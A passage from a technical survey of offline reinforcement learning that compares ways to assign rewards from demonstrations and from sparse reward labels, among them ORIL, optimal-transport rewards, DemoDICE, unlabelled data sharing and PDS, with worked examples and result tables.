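$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log R] + \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log(1-R)]$$

The best output is now $\eta p_E/p_U$. A state that only successful runs visit gets 1. With the uncorrected loss, it would get $1/(1+\eta)$, or 0.8 if a quarter of the unlabelled data is good. Both outputs rise with $p_E/p_U$, so they rank the states in the same order, and with unlimited data the correction would change only the scale of the reward. In practice, the correction probably helps mainly by discouraging memorisation of the demonstrations.

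The correction requires a value for $\eta$, and Żołna and colleagues used 0.5 everywhere. They write that about 25% of the robot-arm episodes succeed, although the number of demonstrations they drew implies a share between a third and 60%. If the true share is 0.25, an $\eta$ of 0.5 is too high, and the loss for a state that only successful runs visit falls without limit as $R$ approaches 1. The classifier then gives the top reward to all such states, and to some that failures visit too.

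These are the average returns on two tasks, where an episode has 400 steps and each step with the task solved earns 1:

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning everything | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Fixed 0/1 labels | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier, without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier, with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| Classifier, with a constraint on early states | 224 | 178 |
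| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The constraint in the second-to-last method discourages the classifier from identifying demonstrations by their first ten observations, which come before any useful behavior. It helped on one task and hurt on the other. On the sliding task, ORIL reached only 69% of the oracle agent's return, although Żołna and colleagues describe it as close to the oracle agent. Still, ORIL clearly beat cloning. When the researchers doubled the data for a simulated walker by adding poor episodes, the return from cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248, while ORIL's stayed at about 830. The same change reduced ORIL's return on a running humanoid from 349 to 254.

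A classifier trained to separate demonstrations from other data needs enough demonstrations to cover the variation in good behaviour, and the two sets must not differ in irrelevant ways. If the demonstrations were recorded in the morning and the other data in the afternoon, the classifier can tell them apart by the light in the room. Holding back a few demonstrations from training shows whether the classifier has memorised the others. If the held-back demonstrations score near 0 while the training demonstrations score near 1, the reward is useless for the rest of the log.

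### The successful part of a demonstration

ORIL treats every step of a demonstration as success, including those before the robot has touched anything. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used a time-guided reward to correct this. They labelled each demonstration 0 up to some step $t_0$ and 1 afterwards, labelled all other data 0, and trained a classifier on these labels.

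The refined version splits the data into halves A and B and trains a classifier on each. It then relabels B with the A classifier and A with the B classifier, and trains two new classifiers on the new labels. Because no classifier labels its own training data, a wrong label that it memorised isn't simply copied into the next round. An unlabelled success that started with a label of 0 can get a higher one.

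Konyushkova and colleagues tested this on the same four robot-arm tasks as ORIL, with 181 to 371 demonstrations per task. In their learning curves, cloning the demonstrations reached between a third and two thirds of the oracle agent's score. Fixed 0/1 labels worked well for putting an object in a box but did worse than cloning on insertion and sliding. ORIL did considerably better than cloning, and the refined time-guided reward was among the best methods on every task and came close to the oracle agent on several. Refinement made little difference to the best policies but improved the weak ones, so the choice of settings mattered less.

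They also labelled individual steps as solved or unsolved in only 16 to 47 demonstrations per task. A classifier trained on those labels alone was unreliable. Adding the unlabelled data to its training set, with every step given the label 0, brought the policy's performance close to the oracle agent's. Using eight times as many labels made almost no further difference.

The time-guided reward needs more supervision than it first appears to. Konyushkova and colleagues labelled the steps of another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose $t_0$ and other settings, which is more episodes than the step-labelling methods used for training. The recordings also stop 20 steps after the robot solves the task, so every demonstration ends in success, which suits a rule based on time. If demonstrations vary greatly in speed, a single $t_0$ will be too early for some, where the classifier will reward the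 approach to the object, and too late for others, where it will ignore part of the success.

The choice of offline RL algorithm also mattered. CRR did well with a learned reward. D4PG learned something on all four tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one. It chooses actions by maximising the value estimate and has no comparable constraint to keep it close to the data. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR copes better with a learned reward because its policy still trains by cloning recorded actions.

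### Optimal transport

A single demonstration is rarely enough to train a classifier. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2023) introduced Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR), which instead measures how closely each logged trajectory resembles the demonstration, without training a reward model. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one set of weights onto another at the lowest total cost.

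Let the logged trajectory have $T$ states $s_i$ and the demonstration $T'$ states $s^e_j$. OTR calculates a cost matrix $C_{ij}=c(s_i,s^e_j)$, the distance between every logged state and every demonstrated one. It then looks for a transport plan $\mu$, where $\mu_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from $s_i$ to $s^e_j$:

$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\mu_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\mu_{ij}=\tfrac1T,\quad \sum_i\mu_{ij}=\tfrac1{T'}$$

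Every logged state has to send out the same weight, and every demonstrated state has to receive the same weight. The reward for a logged state is minus the cost of moving its share:

$$\hat r(s_i) = -\sum_j C_{ij}\,\mu^*_{ij}$$

Suppose that a ball moves along a corridor and the state is its position. The demonstration goes through 0, 2 and 4. A slower trip in the log goes through 0, 1 and 2. With squared distance as the cost, the matrix is:

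| Logged position | Demonstrated 0 | Demonstrated 2 | Demonstrated 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each position sends or receives a third of the weight, so some optimal plan pairs the positions one to one. Pairing them in order has a transport cost of $(0+1+4)/3 = 5/3$, and the other five pairings each have a cost of at least 3. The rewards are therefore 0, −1/3 and −4/3.

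The last position lies exactly on the demonstrated route but gets the lowest reward, because some part of the trip has to be matched to the demonstrated arrival at 4, which the ball never reached. On a trip through 0, 2 and 4, the same position 2 would get a reward of 0. This makes OTR good at recognising an incomplete trip, but offline RL algorithms normally assume that the reward is a function of the state, and here it also depends on the rest of the trip.

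The plan also ignores the order of the states. A ball that makes the trip in reverse, through 4, 2 and 0, gets a perfect 0 at every step. The reversed trip looks different if the state includes velocity, as in Maze2D, but many recordings contain only positions or images. Relabelling a reversed demonstration is an easy test for this fault.

Luo and colleagues measured distance by the angle between state vectors and used an approximate solver that labels a million transitions in about a minute. They then passed the rewards through an exponential, which for AntMaze is $5\exp(T\hat r)$. This turns the three rewards above into 5, 1.84 and 0.09.

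For the running robots, the printed formula is $5\exp(5T\hat r/|A|)$, where $T$ is fixed at 1,000 and $|A|$ is the number of action dimensions, which is 3 for Hopper. Taken literally, it gives shorter runs less reward per step. If the average distance from the demonstration is 0.1, the reward is about 4.2 per step for a run of 1,000 steps. For a run that is just as close but ends after 100 steps, it is 0.94 per step, because each state has ten times as much weight. A fall that ends a run early therefore lowers the reward for every step, including the good hopping before it.

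They trained IQL on the labelled data with one demonstration per dataset and averaged the results over ten seeds. The table also includes UDS, which keeps the demonstration's true rewards and gives all other data the lowest reward, and DemoDICE, an occupancy-matching method.

| D4RL dataset | Cloning | UDS | ORIL | DemoDICE | OTR | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium | 52.9 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 78.7 | 66.2 |
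| hopper-medium-replay | 18.1 | 49.3 | 82.4 | 39.0 | 84.8 | 94.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 52.5 | 53.9 | 29.7 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 26.0 | 17.7 | 76.3 | 52.2 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.6 | 42.4 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| Total of nine datasets | 466.7 | 494.9 | 588.5 | 585.3 | 685.5 | 692.4 |

OTR almost matched the oracle agent in total, and its scores were also close to the oracle's on AntMaze (384.0 against 378.0) and the robot-hand tasks (122.2 against 118.1). ORIL was better on some datasets but failed badly on hopper-medium-expert. Parity on D4RL is weaker evidence than it looks, since several of these datasets hardly need a reward. On six of the eight robot-hand datasets, OTR and the oracle scored similarly mainly because both failed, with scores below 6 out of 100.

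Luo and colleagues also took the demonstration from the dataset they then labelled, choosing the episode with the highest true return. This is unusually convenient, because a real demonstration may come from a person who moves at a different speed or starts from a different position, and the distances would then reflect those differences too.

### Simpler distances

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, asked whether solving the transport problem is necessary. Their Min-Dist reward is the negative of the distance from a state to the nearest demonstrated state. Seg-Match also accounts roughly for timing. It divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the logged trajectory has steps, and compares each step only with its corresponding segment.

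For the slow trip in the corridor, Min-Dist gives 0, −1 and 0, so it doesn't penalize the ball for stopping halfway. Seg-Match gives 0, −1 and −4, the same as OTR apart from a factor of three. For the backwards trip, Seg-Match gives −16, 0 and −16 instead of a perfect score.

The table gives total D4RL scores with one demonstration. TemporalOT is a version of OTR that only allows matches between steps at similar times.

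| Algorithm and tasks | OTR | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL, nine running and hopping datasets | 661.6 | 695.3 | 708.7 | 679.3 | 709.1 |
| IQL, six AntMaze datasets | 385.2 | 382.7 | 383.9 | 403.9 | 390.3 |
| IQL, eight robot-hand datasets | 137.1 | 139.9 | 133.7 | 129.0 | 147.9 |
| ReBRAC, nine running and hopping datasets | 752.5 | 759.1 | 758.9 | 758.1 | 796.2 |

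Nearest distance does about as well as optimal transport, so OTR's good results come mostly from rewarding closeness to a demonstration rather than from the transport plan. With ReBRAC, a stronger algorithm, the four rewards perform nearly equally, and all do worse than the true reward. The gap is largest on halfcheetah-medium, where the true reward gives 65.6 and the others give between 44.5 and 50.8, only a little above cloning at 42.4. This is consistent with the method, because the demonstration there is the best run of a half-trained policy, and a reward for resembling that run doesn't increase when the agent runs faster. The gap couldn't show up with IQL, which scores only 47.5 there with the true reward.

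More demonstrations can make these rewards worse. With several demonstrations, both teams labelled each run against every demonstration separately and kept the labels with the highest total reward. Luo and colleagues' total score rose slightly, from 685.5 to 694.3, when they went from one demonstration to ten. But over all the offline datasets, Dong and colleagues found that OTR and Min-Dist performed worse as the number grew from 1 to 20, while the two methods that use timing did not. With more demonstrations, a state is more likely to lie near a demonstrated state from the wrong stage of the task.

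The danger is clearest when the agent collects its own data. In Dong and colleagues' interactive experiments on Meta-World, Min-Dist never succeeded at any task. The starting position is a demonstrated state, so an agent can earn a high reward there without making progress. An offline log with long pauses near the start could cause the same failure, leaving the trained policy hovering there. A reward that accounts for timing prevents this as long as the logged behaviour moves at roughly the demonstrator's speed, but novices often move at a different speed.

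### Inverse reinforcement learning and occupancy matching

All the rewards so far depend on resemblance to the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains *why* the demonstrator acted that way. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the occupancy of a policy, the discounted share of its time that it spends on each state-action pair, and $d^E$ for the demonstrator's. A standard form of the objective is

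$$\max_r\ \min_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}_{d^E}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)] - \alpha H(\pi)$$

The inner problem finds the policy that maximizes return under $r$ plus a bonus $\alpha H(\pi)$ for acting randomly. The outer problem adjusts $r$ so that the demonstrator does as well as possible relative to that policy. Without the bonus, a constant reward would solve the outer problem, since every policy is optimal under it. The bonus makes the inner policy act at random under a constant reward, and a reward that singles out the demonstrated behaviour then gives the outer objective a higher value.

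Calculating a new policy's expected reward requires $d^\pi$, which is hard to estimate offline because it depends on where the policy would go. GAIL estimates it by running the policy in the environment, but an offline learner can only run the policy in a dynamics model, a network trained on the log to predict the next state. The model is unreliable where the log has little data. For example, if no recorded ball ever hit a certain wall, the model may predict that the ball passes through it, and the inner policy will take that shortcut. The outer problem then compares the demonstrator with impossible behaviour, which distorts the reward.

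The usual protection is to penalise states that the log doesn't cover. The inner policy maximises $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures uncertainty, for example the disagreement between several models trained on the same log. This is pessimism again, applied while the learner is still inferring the reward. If the penalty is too small, the policy does well in the model but badly in reality. Too large a penalty confines the policy to the best-covered part of the log, and the reward may then fit the demonstrations poorly.

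Occupancy matching avoids the model by restricting the policy to logged transitions. DemoDICE, a method by Kim and colleagues, minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^E) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^U)$$

where KL is a measure of how much two distributions differ and $d^U$ is the occupancy of the unlabelled log. The first term draws the policy towards the demonstrations and the second keeps it within the log. A little algebra shows that this is the same as maximising

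$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}\right] - (1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^U)$$

DemoDICE is also offline RL with a pessimism penalty and a recovered reward, $\log(d^E/d^U)$. A state-action pair that makes up 5% of the demonstrations and 1% of the logged data has a reward of $\log 5$, about 1.6. ORIL's uncorrected classifier estimates the same ratio for states, since $R/(1-R)=p_E/p_U$. The penalty makes the problem solvable offline because it is infinite for any policy that leaves the logged data. The method therefore only has to find weights for recorded transitions, subject to the rule that a policy can't leave a state more often than it arrives there.

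Some versions match states alone, so they can use demonstrations without actions, such as videos. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers one of these versions and compares the dual variables in its solution to the rewards in methods like OTR. Each dual variable measures how much the optimal objective value changes when a matching constraint changes slightly. Another approach, IQ-Learn, learns a single Q-function that determines both a reward and a policy.

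In Luo and colleagues' comparison, DemoDICE beat cloning but scored about 100 points less than OTR in total, and using ten demonstrations instead of one added only four points. With so few demonstrations, the estimate of $d^E$ is poor. Pairs that the demonstrator did not visit get a very low reward however sensible they are, and the policy relies on a few heavily weighted transitions. A user can look for this by checking how evenly the weights are spread.

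### Training on written critiques

A scalar reward for a step does not show what was wrong with it. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the policy on short written comments. Each comment describes the stage of the task, whether the action is good and how the robot should move. A program with hand-written rules for each task produces the comments from quantities such as the distance to an object.

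They fine-tune a small language model to predict the comment from a state and an action, using both the demonstrations and the worse data. Then they freeze it and train a policy by cloning the demonstrations with an extra loss:

$$\max\big(0,\ \ell(\hat a) - \ell(a^E)\big)$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is the language model's average error in predicting the comment on the demonstrator's action when the model is given action $a$ instead. If the policy's action $\hat a$ would receive a different comment from the demonstrator's action $a^E$, the loss is positive, and its gradient indicates how to change the policy's action.

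On pushing two blocks into two targets, the comments raised the success rate of an ordinary cloned policy from 34.4% to 47.2%. DemoDICE managed 3.6%, perhaps because the task has several valid solutions. On inserting a peg, the gain over cloning was less than one point. The results for putting a lid on a box, averaged over five seeds, show what the comments contribute:

| Supervision added to the demonstrations | Ordinary policy | Diffusion policy |
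| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 64.8 |
| Comments reduced to a single reward | 63.6 | 58.4 |
| Comments reduced to categories | 82.0 | 66.8 |
| Full comments | 80.4 | 69.2 |
| Full comments, shuffled at random | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| Comments written by o4-mini | 55.2 | 63.6 |

The shuffled comments serve as a trivial reward. With them, the ordinary policy performs about as well as plain cloning, so the content of the comments matters. The wording seems to matter less. On this task, the ordinary policy did as well with categories for stage, quality and direction as with sentences, though sentences were better for pushing blocks.

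The main drawback is the need for rules, because writing a program that judges progress and action quality is already much of the work of writing a reward function. Comments from o4-mini, OpenAI's general-purpose model, would remove that need, but they did no better than shuffled comments and matched the rules on how to move only 18.8% of the time. Using a larger language model to predict o4-mini's comments raised the diffusion policy to 71.2%, but the results varied by about 12 points between seeds.

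The extra loss also applies only at states in the demonstrations. The worse data help the language model tell good actions from bad ones, but unlike the 0/1 labels in RISE, they can't train the policy to return to a demonstrated state after a mistake.

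## Learning from a small number of reward labels

A person can score part of the log instead of demonstrating the task. For example, they might give the true reward for 10,000 of a million recorded steps. They don't need to be able to do the task, and they can score bad behaviour as well as good. The developer must then decide what to do with the unscored steps and, if the budget allows more labels, which steps to score next.

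### Filling the gaps with zeros

Training only on the steps with reward labels wastes information, because the other steps still show where each action leads. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents unlabelled data sharing (UDS), which keeps every step and gives the unlabelled ones the lowest possible reward. UDS shifts the reward scale so that this lowest reward is zero. If episodes can end early, the shift may change the task, because it changes the value of staying in the episode. Any offline RL algorithm can then train on the combined data.

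Many of the zeros assigned to unlabeled data are wrong, and how much harm they do depends on how the labels are distributed across state-action pairs. If a share $f(s,a)$ of a state-action pair's occurrences in the data have labels, its average reward in the combined data is $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Suppose action A has a true reward of 1 and action B has a true reward of 0.5. If a fifth of each have labels, the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, and A still looks better. But if a fifth of the As and three fifths of the Bs have labels, the averages are 0.2 and 0.3, and B wrongly looks better.

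Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the return of the learned policy $\pi$ is at least

$$J(\beta)\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\beta}-d^{\pi}\big)\,(1-f)\,r}_{\text{reward bias}}\;-\;\text{sampling error}\;+\;\text{policy improvement}$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy of the combined data, and $d^\beta$ and $d^\pi$ are the occupancies of the two policies. The reward bias is large if the learned policy avoids pairs that are common in the data and have high rewards that nobody recorded. The sampling error comes from having too few examples of each state. It shrinks with the square root of their number, so 100 times as much data cuts it to a tenth. The last term is the gain from running offline RL on the combined data instead of copying them. Because the comparison is with $\beta$, adding a lot of bad behaviour also weakens the guarantee.

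The exchange is favourable if the labelled steps are a random sample of the log, because $f$ is then the same everywhere. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy does not change. However, with 1% of the steps labelled, a fixed pessimism penalty is 100 times as large relative to the rewards, so it may need retuning.

Zero rewards also do little harm when the labelled data are near-expert and the unlabelled data are poor. Unlabelled data that are much better than the labelled data improve the behaviour that a pessimistic learner stays close to. Long tasks can benefit too, because the sampling error grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the bias grows only in proportion to it. But the combined data need about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many examples of each state as the labelled data alone to remove one factor of the horizon from the sampling error, or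 10,000 times as many at a discount of 0.99. Yu and colleagues expect UDS to fail when the labelled data are mediocre and narrow and the unlabelled data are broad but no better.

They tested these cases on Hopper with 10,000 labelled steps, about a million unlabelled ones, and CQL. The scores average over ten seeds:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | UDS | UDS with CDS | True rewards for all |
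| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Conservative data sharing (CDS) keeps an unlabelled step only if its pessimistic value estimate is high compared with those of the labelled steps. This fits the theory that the bias is lowest when the data concentrate on state-action pairs that are common in both the labelled data and the learned policy's behaviour.

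Zero rewards most clearly hurt performance when random data were added to medium data. The score rose from 28.7 to 38.9 when the random data had their true rewards, but fell to 9.9 when they had zeros. Yu and colleagues also attribute the loss with expert and medium data to reward bias, but true rewards did no better than zeros there. The medium data themselves caused that loss, which the filter reversed.

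The large gains from unlabelled expert data are less informative, because an agent hardly needs rewards to learn from expert Hopper data. The main comparisons don't include an agent trained with every reward set to zero, so they don't show how much the 10,000 reward labels contributed.

### Zeros against a learned reward

An alternative is to train a reward model on the labelled steps and use it to score the others. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, this usually did worse than UDS. On Hopper with expert and random data, it scored 67.6 and UDS scored 78.6, each over three seeds. In the medium AntMaze, training with the learned reward scored 0.0, while UDS scored 82.7. Training only on the labelled data scored 17.2, and training with true rewards for all the data scored 83.1.

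In AntMaze the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so nearly all of the zeros are correct. The AntMaze result is therefore good evidence that unlabelled data is valuable, but it doesn't show that wrong zeros are harmless. The same probably applies to the ten tasks of lifting and placing objects from camera images, where most of the added data came from other tasks. Success on these tasks averaged 60.8% without the extra data, 67.3% with UDS and 66.4% with true rewards throughout. With the CDS filter, it averaged 75.0% with zeros and 74.8% with true rewards.

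Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of learned rewards to overrated steps. A reward model overrates some steps and underrates others, and the policy learns to favor the overrated ones, whereas UDS never gives a step more than its true reward. However, the learned reward's results varied widely by task. On four door and drawer tasks in Meta-World, it averaged 41.0% success, against 56.4% for UDS. It reached 99.3% on closing the door, compared with 12.3% for UDS, but 0% on opening it, compared with 51.9%.

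### Subtracting the uncertainty

A compromise is to use the reward model's predictions where it has enough labels and assume a reward of zero elsewhere. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Provable Data Sharing (PDS).

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe a state-action pair, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. PDS estimates the weights from the labelled steps by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. It then calculates

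$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\big\},\qquad \sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

Here $\Lambda=\nu I+\sum\phi\phi^\top$, where the sum is over the labelled steps. The number $\nu$ sets the regularisation strength, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the uncertainty to subtract.

In the simplest case, the features are one-hot, so each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. A pair with $n$ labels then has uncertainty $1/\sqrt{\nu+n}$. With $\nu=1$, this is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.316$ for nine labels and 1 for no labels. If all nine labels are 1, the regression estimate is $9/10$, because regularisation pulls it towards zero. With $\alpha=1$, the pair's reward is $0.9-0.316=0.584$. A pair without labels has an estimate of 0, and subtracting its uncertainty gives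 $-1$, which is clipped to a reward of 0, as in UDS. When pairs share features, a label on one also reduces the uncertainty about the others.

Hu and colleagues' theory requires a much larger $\alpha$. For ten pairs with nine labels each, rewards between 0 and 1, and 90% confidence, their formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 6.3. Even a pair whose labels are all 1 would then get a reward of zero. Each pair would need about 60 labels before a pair with all its labels equal to 1 got a reward above zero.

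Their bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one is, without constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers the optimal policy's behaviour. Unlabelled data shrink only the first term. They help the learner predict where actions lead, but no amount of them can replace reward labels.

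This guarantee holds for linear MDPs, in which the reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in known features. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to kernel functions, which can represent non-linear rewards. The reward again falls to zero when labels are scarce or the unlabelled data differ greatly from the labelled data.

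In practice, Hu and colleagues train ten neural networks to predict the reward. They take the lowest of the ten predictions and subtract $k$ times their standard deviation. The multiplier $k$ is 25 times the relative drop in average predicted reward from the labelled data to the unlabelled data, so a 10% drop gives $k=2.5$. If the average is the same or higher on the unlabelled data, $k$ is zero, and taking the lowest prediction is the only protection. The linear theory doesn't cover this version.

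They ran it with IQL over five seeds. These results use 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled steps:

| Robot, labelled / unlabelled | UDS | Learned reward | PDS | True rewards for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium / medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper, expert / random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper, random / expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d, expert / random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
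| Walker2d, random / expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the plain learned reward beat UDS on seven of the ten dataset combinations for these robots, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. On Hopper, with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, UDS scored 95.9 in Yu and colleagues' experiment and 4.3 in Hu and colleagues'. In Hu and colleagues' version, a third of the data were random steps with positive rewards and the expert steps all had zero reward, so the rewards favoured the random behaviour. In Yu and colleagues' version, only 1% of the data had labels. The two teams also used different offline RL algorithms, so the amount of labelled data may not fully explain the difference.

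PDS scored higher than training with the true rewards in every row of the table (101.4 against 15.8 in the last row). More accurate rewards can't explain this. A reward model trained only on random behaviour has to extrapolate to expert behaviour. If it overrates the expert steps, the policy may copy them more closely than it would with the true reward. That helps here, but it doesn't show that the model recovered the true reward. The AntMaze results are better evidence for the penalty. On one group of tasks with varied data, PDS scored 53.2, the plain learned reward 20.2 and UDS 8.7. On another group, PDS and the plain learned reward scored almost the same, 42.5 and 42.2.

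### Choosing which states to label

The methods so far take the labels as given. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, asked which states a person should label on a fixed budget. (The same question arises for preference labels, where the learner chooses which segments to compare.)

This setting does not use the labels to train a reward model. A label on a state applies to every recorded step from that state, and states without labels get zero or the lowest reward, as in UDS. Q-learning then produces a policy. Because a label gives no information about other states, the choice of which states to label matters a great deal.

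They tested simple rules for choosing states. Uniform sampling picks them at random. Visitation sampling favours states that are common in the log, and its on-policy version favours states that the current policy visits. Guided sampling starts like visitation and gradually shifts towards states that lead directly to the one with the highest estimated value. The table shows average returns over 100 seeds, with the best possible selection for comparison:

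| Task, share of states labelled | Uniform | Visitation | On-policy visitation | Guided | Best selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph, 10% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Tree, 30% | 10.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| TwoRooms, 50% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| CliffWalk, 30% | −1274.6 | −462.5 | −93.0 | −370.0 | −84.0 |

No labelling rule is best in every environment. In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a bottleneck that rarely appears in the logged data, so rules based on visitation tend to miss it. In CliffWalk, every step has a negative reward, and falling off the cliff has a much larger penalty. If unlabelled states get zero reward there, they look better than any labelled state, and the policy moves toward them. Labelling the states that the policy currently visits corrects this quickly.

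The best selections of states to label usually include the goal and states along the best route. Where actions have random outcomes, the selections also include states beside the route, from which the agent has to recover. They include traps early, since a policy can't learn to avoid a penalty that isn't in its data.

Finding these selections requires an evaluator that returns the true performance of any policy. Choosing 25 of 50 states to label gives about $1.3\times10^{14}$ possible selections, which would take 120,000 years to try at 2,000 a minute, though Chaudhari and colleagues estimated about a million years. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the policy most, takes at most 950 evaluations and came close to the best selection. But measuring the true return of 950 policies provides far more information than an offline learner normally gets. An evolutionary search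 with fewer evaluations did only about as well as guided sampling, which needs no evaluations.

### Choosing labels for a reward model

If the developer keeps the labels, one label can inform the rewards of many similar steps. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study this case with a method called SURE, which uses PDS to turn the labels into rewards. They prove that after $b$ labels, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the optimal return by at most

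$$E_{\text{log}}+\frac{2\,\alpha_b\,U_b}{1-\gamma},\qquad U_b^2=\sum_{s,a} d^{*}(s,a)\,\sigma_b(s,a)^2$$

The first term is the error of offline RL on the fixed log, and labels can't change it. In the second, $d^{*}$ is the optimal policy's occupancy, so $U_b$ is the reward uncertainty averaged over the state-action pairs that this policy visits. A label is therefore most useful if it reduces uncertainty about those pairs, and uncertainty about other pairs doesn't matter.

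The proof relies on the PDS reward underestimating the true reward. Replacing the true reward with the PDS reward lowers the optimal policy's reward by at most $2\alpha_b\sigma_b$ per step, which gives the second term. Offline RL then comes within $E_{\text{log}}$ of the best return under the PDS reward. The learned policy's true return is at least as high as its return under the PDS reward, so this last step adds nothing to the bound. Like the PDS bound, this one assumes a linear MDP with known features.

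Nobody knows the optimal policy's route in advance, so SURE estimates it from the current policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the PDS reward to the labels collected so far and run offline RL.
2. Take the recorded steps with the highest estimated values as temporary targets.
3. For each unlabelled step, estimate how much of the policy's discounted future would resemble the targets, and mix the result with how common the step is in the log. This gives a weight $\rho_b(s,a)$.
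4. Label the steps with the highest scores:

$$\rho_b(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma_b(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma_b(s,a)^2}$$

This score stands in for the exact reduction in weighted uncertainty and takes less computation, but the two can rank pairs differently. With one-hot features and regularisation 1, a pair with $n$ labels and weight $\rho$ scores $\rho/(n+2)$, while the exact reduction is $\rho/((n+1)(n+2))$. Suppose a pair with nine labels has six times the weight of a pair with none. SURE scores them 0.55 and 0.50, so it labels the first pair a tenth time. The exact reductions are 0.05 and 0.50, so the exact rule would label the second pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that the uncertainty term falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{B}$ for a budget of $B$ labels, but only for the exact rule with fixed weights.

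They compared the two rules on small linear MDPs where the theory applies, with 4,096 recorded steps and 30 seeds. With 48 states, both rules needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return obtained with every step labelled, and uniform sampling needed 132. Every reported count is 4 plus a power of two, which suggests that they measured performance only at those budgets, so the two rules may not need exactly the same number of labels.

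The other experiments use tasks where the features have to be learned and the linear assumptions need not hold. SURE began with 64 random labels, added 64 per round, and trained its policies with IQL. The table gives the percentage of states that each rule had to label to reach 95% of the full-label return, averaged over 50 trials:

| Dataset | SURE | Information-directed | Targets only | Uncertainty only | Uniform |
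| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maze2d-medium | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 2.25 |
| maze2d-large | 0.15 | 0.64 | 2.51 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 0.71 | 6.18 | 4.10 | 2.49 | 7.06 |

The information-directed rule chooses labels that should reveal which of several promising policies has the highest return. The next two columns show rules that each use only one of SURE's two factors. SURE needed far fewer labels than either of these rules, so both factors matter.

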